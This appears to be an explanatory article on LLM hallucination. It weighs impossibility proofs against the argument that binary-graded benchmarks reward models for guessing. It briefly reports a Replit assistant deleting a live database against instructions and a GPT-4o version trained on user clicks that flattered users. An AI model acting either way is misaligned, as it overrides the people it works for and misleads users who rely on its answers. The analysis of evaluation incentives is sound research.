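# Is AI unreliability a matter of evaluation and accountability, or an inherent limit?

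## What is being disputed when AI is called unreliable?

Large language models are computer programs trained on very large collections of text to produce new text. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and "agents" that carry out tasks such as editing code or buying goods with little supervision. These systems confidently state falsehoods and fail at tasks they have done before. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the failures are inherent in the technology. Others attribute much of the problem to how companies test the systems and how seldom anyone is held accountable for the errors. If they are right, better tests, outside audits and legal liability should reduce it. Critics object that this explanation excuses the developers, who decide what to build and when to release it.

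Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) open their *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with an example of the kind of failure in dispute. On 11 November 2025, three assistants were asked "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly traded on the New York Stock Exchange, although the initials don't match. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The paper marks all three answers wrong. Either "Production Guild of Great Britain" or "I don't know" would have been acceptable.

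Each of the three answers is a hallucination, meaning a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. A misspelling is not a hallucination, nor is a wrong date that the model presents as a guess. Declining to answer, as in "I don't know", is usually called abstention.

Calibration is agreement between the confidence a model states or implies and how often it is right. In the standard example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that got every question wrong would have a perfect calibration score if it put its confidence at 0% each time.

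Reliability is broader than any of these. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow the concept from aviation, nuclear power and car-making, and divide it into four parts: whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with small changes in its conditions, whether its confidence predicts its failures, and how much damage those failures do. The average success rate doesn't measure any of these. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks. One always fails at the same kind of task, so its owner can give that work to somebody else, but the other fails at random, so its owner has to check everything. Failures also differ in severity. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database after being told not to, which is more harmful than formatting a table badly.

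### Where people decide

The organisations that build AI models, called developers, work in stages. A model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths. In the first stage, pretraining, an automatic procedure runs an enormous body of text through the network and corrects the connections after each mistake until the network predicts the next word well, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. People choose the text, the size of the network and the training goal. Nobody marks the sentences true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses, so the network gets only examples of fluent language. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text.

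Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a set of "reward signals" rates them, and the training procedure makes the highly rated kind more likely. The signals cover things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Engineers choose the signals and how much each one counts.

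Next the developer tests the candidate model, largely with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. SimpleQA, for example, has 4,326 short factual questions. Whoever writes the rule decides how to score an abstention, and on most popular benchmarks it scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. OpenAI also has experienced staff use each new model and tests it with a small number of users.

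Then somebody chooses which version to release. In April 2025 OpenAI had a new version of GPT-4o ready, trained partly on a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The formal tests looked good and trial users liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, found that it flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and began withdrawing it within days. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call", the company wrote of the release. The same steps determine how often an assistant makes things up, though the fault in this case was flattery.

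After a model is released, another party, the deployer, usually puts it to use with its own customers or staff. New York City was a deployer when its chatbot gave business owners advice that would have led them to break the law, one of the incidents Rabanser and colleagues list. A deployer rarely has any say in how the model is trained, but it does choose what the model is used for.

### Four meanings of "inherent"

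Whether anyone could have prevented the PGGB answers depends on what "inherent" means, and people who write about hallucination use the word to mean at least four things.

In its widest use, "inherent limit" covers every computer program. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that for any language model a computer can run, there is some set of questions and correct answers on which the model will make mistakes, whatever its design, training data or prompts. It counts any departure from the single correct output as a hallucination, so "I don't know" normally counts. If this is the limit, nobody is to blame for it, because nobody could have built a system without it. But the theorem has no bearing on the PGGB question, because it applies equally to ChatGPT and to a lookup table of acronyms, and a programmer could write a table that gets this question right every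 time.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a narrower claim about any model fitted to text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint behind the *Nature* paper, they argue that a base model will produce errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. Some facts follow no pattern. A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday unless the text states it, but a model that has learned how sentences about birthdays are written will supply a plausible date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the base model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. They do not assume a particular network design or word-by-word prediction.

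The argument covers only the base model, though, which customers do not use. A system that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would imitate the training text badly. Pretraining rules out such a system, but post-training need not. The expansion of an obscure acronym is very likely one of these patternless facts. On this account, no one could reasonably have stopped the base model from inventing an expansion, but the developer had the chance to teach the assistant to abstain during post-training.

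Others place the limit in the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that a transformer only extends patterns of words. In their view, it has no access to the world those words describe, so where the training text is sparse it continues in the same fluent style, and no change of rewards can alter that. Their further claim that such a model cannot decline to answer is too strong, because "I don't know" is also a string of words. They concede this when they call learned abstention one more pattern. The important question is whether models abstain at the right moments, and only experiments can settle that.

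*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) proposes a remedy that also changes the question of blame. A separate checking program picks out each factual claim in the model's draft and looks for it in a structured database. If a claim fails the check, the system declines to answer. On questions about subjects such as rivers and philosophers, the combined system gave no false answers, and its factual responses were 89.1% accurate. The test assumed that the checker extracts every claim perfectly, which real software does not, and the method works only where a suitable database exists. Even so, if the result holds up, a developer who sells a transformer without such a checker for these questions has passed over a safer design.

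Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that computing time limits what a transformer can do. For an input of N tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by d numbers, a transformer performs on the order of N² × d operations, however hard the question is. Some tasks need more than that, such as confirming by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible, which requires comparing about 10¹⁷ routes. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model given such a task will in general get it wrong, and that a second model will be no better at checking the result. They add that several models working together can do more than one. Recalling what four letters stand for takes very little computation, so this limit does not apply to the PGGB case either.

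For a customer, a fault is inherent if it comes with the product. A clinic that licenses a chatbot, for example, cannot retrain it. But the product includes more than the model. It also includes web search, standing instructions, filters, and how readily the system abstains. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three well-known models for the title of Kalai's own doctoral dissertation. All three got both the title and the year wrong, and none of them searched the web. The developer decides whether a product has a search tool and when the tool should run, and the deployer decides whether the result is good enough for the clinic, so people are responsible for an error that is "inherent" to the product in this sense.

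Published work sometimes confuses the different meanings of "unreliable." Ackermann and Emanuilov cite the proof by Xu and colleagues to support their case against transformers. But that proof applies to everything computable, so if it counted against transformers, it would count equally against the database checker they recommend.

### Three positions

On the inherent-limit view, errors follow from how the models work, so people must design around the errors or keep the models away from tasks where a falsehood does harm. Ackermann and Emanuilov, writing against OpenAI in particular, put this view most bluntly.

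They were attacking the evaluation half of the evaluation and accountability position. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as a product of training objectives and test incentives, "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Because benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, a model that guesses outscores one that abstains, and developers keep the version with the higher score. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI. That does not make the argument wrong, but it is relevant because the argument spreads responsibility over a whole field's habits. The accountability half brings in auditors, regulators and courts. *LAAF* (2026), a review of accountability for language models, frames its question as "if this system causes harm, who is responsible and what happens next?"

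Another view is that unreliability is the developer's choice, because companies decide which test results to act on before they release a model. The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI. It said that until the flattery episode, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, not to block launches. It promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch in future, which no theorem or public leaderboard had prevented it from doing earlier.

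A person can hold more than one of these views. *LAAF* treats hallucination as a lasting property of generative models and concludes that it must be "governed rather than waited out", so it accepts both an inherent limit and the need for accountability. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a tool for rating how reliable a model seems to its users, treats mathematical limits, benchmark scoring and people's preference for agreeable answers as complementary explanations. OpenAI says in the same post that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, and that hallucinations are nevertheless avoidable. These claims are consistent because a model can abstain when it has no answer.

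Much of the remaining disagreement comes from treating the claim that errors cannot be eliminated as if it meant they cannot be reduced. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that any model will fail on infinitely many inputs. They then prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of meeting one of those inputs can be made as small as one likes. Both results can hold because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. For example, there are infinitely many questions more than a trillion characters long, but no one will ever ask one. The proof does not guarantee that a developer can obtain enough data in practice.

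Hallucination rates have fallen considerably since the early models, according to Kalai and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, judges that present techniques reduce failures but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. People can set that required level, and it need not be zero. Aviation engineers do not expect to eliminate failures either. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

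## What do the proofs that errors are inevitable establish?

A target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours is sensible only if engineers can, in principle, reach it. Several researchers have published proofs that seem to set a lower limit on the errors of language models, but they define errors differently and their limits apply to different systems.

### The diagonal argument

Xu and colleagues assume an idealised world in which every question has exactly one correct answer. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that accepts any string of characters and always stops and outputs a string. They say a model hallucinates if, however much it is trained, it gets at least one question wrong.

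Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Every question is a finite string, so one can number all the questions and put them in a list. The models go in a second list. An infinite table then records how each model would answer each question. Here is a made-up corner of that table, in which every answer is a number:

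| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **7** | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 7 | **3** | 5 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 3 | **9** | 1 |
| Model 3 | 7 | 2 | 6 | **1** |
| Correct answer | 8 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

Xu and colleagues fill in the bottom row of correct answers last. They make each correct answer differ from the bold diagonal entry above it, here by adding one. Model 0 answers 7 to question 0, so the correct answer is 8. Model 1 answers 3 to question 1, so the correct answer is 4. Model k is always wrong about question k, so every model in the infinite list is wrong at least once.

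Xu and colleagues show that a model cannot learn the bottom row from examples. They give every stage of training its own row, with one for the untrained model, another for the same model after one example, and so on. They number the rows so that a model trained on j examples never appears before row j. Its examples are questions 0 to j − 1, which don't include its own diagonal question, so they can still choose a correct answer to that question that differs from the model's.

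With a small change, each model makes infinitely many errors. Suppose the correct answer to question 3 has to differ from every answer given by models 0, 1, 2 and 3, and likewise for every other question. (The bottom row above already meets this condition.) Then model 0 is wrong about every question, and model 1,000 is wrong about every question from number 1,000 onwards.

The proofs establish that for any list of models a program could generate, there is a computable set of correct answers on which every model in the list makes infinitely many errors at every stage of training. Today's language models all fit in one such list, because their running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The result also holds for any single computable model, since a list can contain just one.

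The argument starts with a list of models and then constructs a "truth" that differs from each model's answers. Nobody constructed the facts of the real world that way. Xu and colleagues reason that real models must hallucinate because their formal world is part of the real one, but the diagonal argument does not identify any real question that a model gets wrong. A program outside the list can also easily compute the bottom row, by running model k on question k and adding one to the result.

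Xu and colleagues state, as a direct corollary of their theorem, that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids such as databases, programmed rules and human control. This may be good advice, but the theorem does not support it. The theorem is an equally strong objection to an aircraft's autopilot, which regulators certify because it performs well on the inputs it receives in real flights.

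They also make concessions that narrow the result. They write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, which is more lenient toward abstention than their formal definition. They also exempt models that can consult outside knowledge, since such models learn about the truth from something other than training examples. This exemption is too broad mathematically, because a model with a fixed database attached is still a computable function, and one can build a bottom row against it as well. But the exemption is right in practice, because a database of real acronyms improves the answers to real questions.

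### Infinitely many errors that almost nobody meets

Suzuki and colleagues strengthen this theorem before replying to it. They prove that there is a single set of correct answers that no computable model can reproduce without error. That set cannot be computable, since a program that computed it would be a model without errors.

They reply that infinitely many errors can still be rare. Suppose, for example, that half of all queries are question 0, a quarter are question 1, an eighth are question 2, and so on. The diagonal construction guarantees that model 20 is wrong about every question from number 20 onwards, but those infinitely many questions together make up only about one query in a million.

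Suzuki and colleagues use a deliberately crude algorithm to prove that the error rate can always shrink. It memorises the questions and answers in its training data and returns a blank for any other question. They assume that the training questions come from the same source as users' questions and that every training answer is acceptable. With enough training data, the chance that a user asks a question the algorithm has not memorised then becomes as small as one likes.

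The data this method needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. "What does PGGB stand for?" has 25 characters, and an alphabet of only 26 letters and a space allows about 6 × 10³⁵ strings of that length. Suzuki and colleagues prove that below a certain amount of data, which also grows exponentially, any algorithm will be wrong at least half the time on average for some combination of correct answers and question frequencies. They do not treat this worst case as a forecast for real models. They take it to mean that a useful theory has to include the regularities of language, which a memoriser ignores.

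They conclude that wherever hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limit proved by the diagonal argument. This succeeds as an answer to Xu and colleagues, but it establishes much less about blame, because the right data and algorithm only have to exist, "regardless of whether it is realistically preparable". No developer can collect 10³⁵ examples, or a birthday that nobody wrote down, so an error can be a data problem without anyone having neglected to collect the data.

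How improbable an error must be also depends on the harm it would do. Suzuki and colleagues point to data compression, which works well even though engineers ignore very improbable messages, but they grant that what counts as improbable enough can differ between fields. A rate that is acceptable for lost messages can be too high for wrong drug doses.

### Questions that are too hard or have no answer

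Xu and colleagues list several problems that computers can't reliably solve, even when nobody has constructed the correct answers to make a computer fail. One is listing every string of a given length that uses two letters. There are more than a billion such strings of length 30, so no model can list them in a reasonable time. Another is the subset-sum problem, which is deciding whether any numbers in a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. A set of forty numbers has about a trillion subsets. Most computer scientists believe that some problems take much longer to solve than their solutions take to check (P ≠ NP). If they are right, no method solves every case of subset-sum quickly. Deciding whether one statement follows from another in first-order logic, the standard language of mathematical logic, is harder still, because no program, however fast, gets every case right.

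These limits apply to the hardest cases, and a model may still do well on the particular sum a user types in. It can also use a tool, such as a short program that will print the billion strings, given enough time.

These limits also don't force a model to state a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a request to decrypt a message. No feasible computer can break a sound cipher, but "I don't know" is a valid response. Similarly, a program answering questions in logic can search for a proof until its time runs out, answer "yes" if it finds one and abstain otherwise. It will never give a wrong answer, though it will leave many questions unanswered.

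Abstaining also works for questions that have no available answer, such as when someone with no recorded birthday was born. Another example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Suzuki and colleagues point out that a model can say so.

### Why fitting text produces errors

The reply that errors may be rare does not answer a proof about how often errors occur. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, gave such a proof for models that generate statements unprompted and never abstain. In the 2025 preprint and the 2026 *Nature* paper, they and two co-authors extended it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

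Kalai and colleagues compare generating valid text with a task that looks easier, which is judging whether a given text is valid. They call it Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution (the source from which the training text comes). The other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every text. It labels a text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. They then prove that

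err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model gets wrong as a judge.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts among all the plausible ones.
- δ (delta) concerns the texts that the model rates above the threshold of 1/|E|. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and their total probability in the training distribution.

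The inequality holds for any model, provided the training distribution contains no errors and the number of plausible texts is finite. Real text contains falsehoods, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate further.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts an error, the model has given that text a probability above 1/|E|, while the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the judge rejects a valid text, the model has given that text a low probability. When δ is small, the model gives the low-probability texts as a group about as much probability as they have in the training distribution. The valid texts in that group receive at most |V|/|E| in total, so the rest goes to errors.

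Suppose a model has to complete "Her birthday is" for a woman it has no information about, and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each date's probability of 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the right date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is one half. No text is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The true rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%, so the bound is almost exact in this case.

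### How many birthdays a base model gets wrong

To turn this into an overall error rate, we need to know how often people will ask about someone missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate that frequency with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations that are of things seen only once to estimate the chance that the next will be of something new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is a new species is about 20%.

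They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. For facts that follow no pattern, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. For birthdays it is 364.

Suppose a training set contains a billion statements about birthdays, and 20% of them concern people who appear only once. The term 2/|E| and the term with N each subtract about half a percentage point, so a base model with δ near zero will be wrong on at least about 19% of birthday questions. This is close to the 20% that Kalai and colleagues quote as a rule of thumb. With only a million statements, the term with N is much larger and the guaranteed minimum error rate drops to about 8%, so the rule of thumb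 holds only for large training sets.

The guaranteed errors fall on people who are missing from the data. A model could memorise the birthdays of everyone who appears once, but the number of such people helps to estimate how many are missing. The 20% is a share of questions, not of people, so a celebrity whom everybody asks about counts many times.

In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues explain why no training method avoids this. If a person's birthday never appears in the data and follows no pattern, the trained model would be the same whatever the date was, so the date might as well be drawn at random after training. The supplement also describes a simple algorithm that nearly reaches the bound by memorising every birthday it has seen and spreading its guesses evenly over the calendar for the rest. In the example with a billion statements, it would be wrong on just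 under 20% of questions. The lowest achievable error rate for a calibrated base model in this setting is therefore between about 19% and 20%.

### Why the bound does not bind a model that abstains

Everything so far depends on δ being small. Pretraining makes it small because it penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the text that came next. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is not zero, the model could lower its penalty by scaling the probabilities of all its highly rated texts up or down. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment will make it during training, so δ ends up near zero. They describe this as a weak form of calibration. It differs slightly from a weather forecaster's calibration because it concerns how well the model's probabilities match the frequencies of texts.

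Suppose the model in the birthday example always replies "I don't know", while the training text always gives the date. The reply counts as valid, so |V| is 2. Only this reply is above the threshold. The model gives it a probability of 1 and the training distribution gives it 0, so δ is 1. As a judge, the model still rejects the right date, so err_iiv is still one half. The inequality now gives a lower bound on the error rate of 1 − 2/364 − 1, which is slightly below zero and so doesn't constrain it. The model in fact makes no errors.

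Kalai and colleagues therefore write that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Their preprint reproduces measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions that fit this account. The base model's probabilities matched its success rate well, but the match was weaker after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

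Adding abstentions to the training text does not solve the problem. Suppose that writers who discuss obscure people's birthdays say "unknown" 30% of the time. A calibrated base model will do the same, and for people missing from its data it will invent a date in the other 70% of cases. It reproduces how often the writers did not know, regardless of what it has learned itself. The theorem neither rules out nor proves that post-training can correct this.

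### Errors that the singleton bound does not explain

The bound assumes that each fact has only one wording and that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data. Kalai and colleagues call the second assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails. They report that a later empirical study by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns (2025) largely confirms the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

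Training text repeats country capitals many times, so their singleton rate is zero and the bound gives no information, and models rarely get them wrong. The bound does not easily explain why models have often invented references to books and articles, because authors publicise their work and most titles should appear several times. Kalai and colleagues attribute the inventions to the network storing titles poorly, since a database filled from the same training data would do better. If they are right, a large class of hallucinations does not come from missing facts, and better engineering could remove it.

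An extension of the inequality implies that if no model of a certain type can judge validity well, every model of that type must make errors. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of" both times. If the two openings are equally common and the choice is between "her mind" and "his mind", the model must be wrong at least half the time. No amount of training data could fix this, but a network that predicts from the whole sentence does not have the problem.

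In a more recent case, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. Like other language models, it receives words in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word and found the single D. An error can thus be built into one product even when its developer can already avoid it in another.

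### The cost of covering everything

A model can avoid errors by keeping to a few safe answers, but it then leaves out other valid ones. Kalai and colleagues summarise two papers on this trade-off: *Language Generation in the Limit* by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024), and *On the Limits of Language Generation* by Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas (2025). A "language" here is any set of valid texts. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text, a failure known as mode collapse.

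Suppose a learner has seen the numbers 2, 4, 8 and 16 and has to produce more of the same kind. The rule might be "even numbers" or "powers of two". The learner can safely produce 32, which fits both rules, but 6 would be an error if the rule is "powers of two". If the rule is "even numbers", a learner that sticks to powers of two will never make a mistake, but it will miss valid answers such as 6. A few more examples would settle the choice between these two rules, but the theorems concern much larger families of possible rules.

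How much this trade-off matters depends on whether the user wants breadth. Someone who asks what PGGB stands for wants one right answer, so abstaining gives up breadth they didn't ask for. Someone who wants names for a bakery wants variety, but hardly any name counts as an error. The trade-off is serious for a lawyer who asks for every relevant precedent, because they need both validity and breadth. Even then, the trade-off is between making no errors and covering everything. As Kalai and colleagues report it, it does not determine how many real precedents a model must leave out to avoid most of the false ones.

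### Combining what the parts of a model contain

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) argues that even a model that had learned perfectly from complete data would still face a limit when assembling an answer from information spread over its many internal parts. An ideal answer would represent the parts' knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what they supplied, use every relevant part, and be the best that the available knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the parts can achieve all four when they compete to supply a fact that they all contain.

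The proof treats the parts as bidders in an auction for influence over the answer. It relies on the Green–Laffont theorem from mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with setting rules for self-interested participants. Under that theorem, rules that make honesty worthwhile and produce the best outcome cannot in general also make the payments balance. In Karpowicz's version, the imbalance is confidence that none of the parts supplied.

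Two other versions of the theorem drop the auction. In one, the parts give probabilities, and in the other, the parts are contributions inside a transformer, which adds them on a logarithmic scale. Suppose two parts each choose between the same two words. One gives the first word a 90% chance, or odds of 9 to 1, and the other gives it 60%, or 1.5 to 1. Adding logarithms multiplies the odds, so the combined odds are 13.5 to 1, or 93%, which is higher than either part's probability. The increase is reasonable if the parts drew on separate evidence, but the result is overconfident if they drew on the same evidence.

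In the revised version of the paper, Karpowicz writes that the theorem does not show that every model or every query must fail, and that the obstacle can disappear where the parts do not compete. The theorem also does not show that the answer is false, since an overconfident answer can be correct. The measured excess depends on how the analyst divides up the network. Counting the two parts in the example as one removes the excess without changing the model's output. Karpowicz offers small worked examples but no experiments on real models, so the paper does not show how often the theorem's conditions hold in practice.

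Karpowicz's own example shows that this does not prove models must state falsehoods. A user asks how trade talks between two countries ended. The model has the information that the talks took place and that one side wanted a trade agreement, but not the outcome. It could reply that the countries were negotiating an agreement and that it has no information about the result. Karpowicz counts this reply as less than ideal because a user may find it less satisfying than an invented answer, such as a 15% cut in tariffs. But the reply is true and contains no hallucination in the ordinary sense.

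Nothing inside a model can certify in every case that an answer is true. The paper's more practical result is that, under certain conditions, a program can check whether an answer stays within what an approved body of documents implies. Karpowicz stresses that an answer can pass this check and still be false, because the documents may be wrong. He also cites a related result by Karbasi and colleagues (2025), who show that an automatic detector cannot identify hallucinations in general if it learns only from correct statements, but that detection becomes possible once experts also supply labelled errors. In both cases people have to provide something that the training text lacks.

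The table lists what each of these results rules out.

| Result | Main assumptions | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | One correct answer per question; the truth may be any computable function | A model that is right about everything in every possible world | How often a model errs on real questions |
| Rare errors (Suzuki and colleagues) | Acceptable training answers; training questions from the same source as users' questions; unlimited data | Using the diagonal argument to explain errors in practice | Whether anyone can obtain enough data |
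| Hard and undecidable problems (Xu and colleagues) | Limited computing time for some problems, none for others; P ≠ NP in some cases | Correct answers to every case | Easy cases, outside tools and abstention |
| Is-It-Valid inequality and singleton bound (Kalai and colleagues) | Error-free training text and small δ; patternless facts for the singleton bound | A calibrated base model that never invents such facts | Assistants that abstain |
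| Breadth against validity (Kleinberg and Mullainathan; Kalavasis and colleagues) | Broad classes of languages; a model that goes beyond its examples | Full coverage without any invalid text | Narrower models, and how much breadth a low error rate costs |
| Limits on combining knowledge (Karpowicz) | Internal parts that compete or disagree; a chosen way of dividing up the model | An answer with all four ideal properties at once | Whether the answer is true, and how often the conditions hold |

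## How do accuracy scores reward guessing?

The proofs about birthdays don't rule out training an assistant to abstain, yet assistants still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this guessing to benchmarks in their 2025 preprint and again in *Nature* in April 2026. Most benchmarks use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both errors and abstentions. A student graded this way loses nothing by bluffing, and Kalai and colleagues argue that language models are always in the same position.

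Their argument combines arithmetic about scores with a claim about how developers respond to them. The arithmetic is indisputable. The claim about developers is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it.

### Why abstaining never wins

Suppose a model faces a question under binary grading. Kalai and colleagues assume that the number of plausible answers is finite and that the grader accepts at least one answer other than "I don't know". The model can give each answer a probability of being correct. Because at least one is correct, these probabilities add up to at least 1, so they can't all be zero. If the likeliest answer has probability p, giving it earns on average

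p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

points, which is more than zero. Abstaining earns exactly zero. However little the model knows, abstaining is never its best choice.

A guess at a stranger's birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average. Ravikumar (2026) notes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that a blind guess is worth a quarter of a point on MMLU and HellaSwag, two older benchmarks whose multiple-choice questions have four options. The proof still holds with web search, because guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing useful. When the grader requires a date, a true but vague answer such as "sometime in autumn" also earns nothing, so a model does better to name a day.

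The proof does not apply where "nobody can tell" is the correct answer. The Bias Benchmark for QA, for instance, describes a Christian and a Muslim who both fled the scene of a bombing, and asks which of them probably planted the bomb. A model that picks either one gets the question wrong.

Adding a special test for hallucination is not enough, because most of the main tests give credit for guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem with a verbal tic. If an assistant starts too many replies with "Certainly", one extra test can cure the habit, because no other test gives credit for the word. A cautious model that knows the answers to 60% of questions and abstains on the rest scores 60 on an accuracy test. A bluffing model that knows just as much but guesses the rest, and gets a quarter of those guesses right, scores 70. If one test in ten deducts a point for each error, the bluffing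 model scores 40 on that test but still averages 67 across all ten, against 60 for the cautious model.

### What a penalty changes

Let L be the number of points that a wrong answer costs, when a correct answer earns 1 and an abstention 0. A model with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

if it answers. This is more than zero when p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold

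t = L/(1 + L).

| Error penalty (L) | Confidence above which answering pays (t) | Average score for answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The top row shows binary grading. A tester who prefers to start from a threshold can rearrange the formula as L = t/(1 − t). For a 75% threshold, this gives a penalty of 3, which the preprint mistakenly lists as 2. On a four-option question, a penalty of one third of a point is enough to make a blind guess worth zero on average.

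Deducting marks for errors is not new. Kalai and colleagues mention several exams that do this or used to, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT.

### Two OpenAI models on one test

In the OpenAI post that accompanied the preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The table also gives their scores under three penalties, in points per 100 questions.

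| | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Score at L = 0 | 24 | 22 |
| Score at L = 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score at L = 3 | −201 | −56 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher on plain accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of L for each error, o4-mini scores 24 − 75L and the newer model scores 22 − 26L. The scores are equal when L is 2/49, or about 0.04, and any larger penalty puts the newer model ahead. Because the published percentages are rounded, the crossing point could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06. A penalty of 0.04 corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 4%, so a user would prefer o4-mini only if they thought an answer was worth having even when it was 95% likely to be false.

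At L = 1 both models score below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would beat them both, though that isn't a reason to use it. The penalty was applied after the models had answered, and they might have abstained more if their instructions had announced it. The ranking depends heavily on L, so a benchmark maker who sets a high penalty can make a program that never answers rank first.

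The comparison is also weak evidence about cause, because the two models differ in far more than their willingness to guess. And OpenAI released the newer, more cautious model despite its lower accuracy score.

### Ten influential benchmarks

In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that developers and researchers often cite, and found that nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". Eight of the ten came from two public leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which consists of software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields.

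The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions reserve 5 or 6 for a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations, and 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user in any meaningful way. Kalai and colleagues suspect from these instructions that an honest abstention would score 3 or 4, but they didn't measure this. They add that language models sometimes accept long, wrong answers when grading, which rewards bluffing even more.

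Although Humanity's Last Exam publishes a calibration error next to its accuracy score, its headline figure was accuracy. The calibration error was above 70% for most models at the time.

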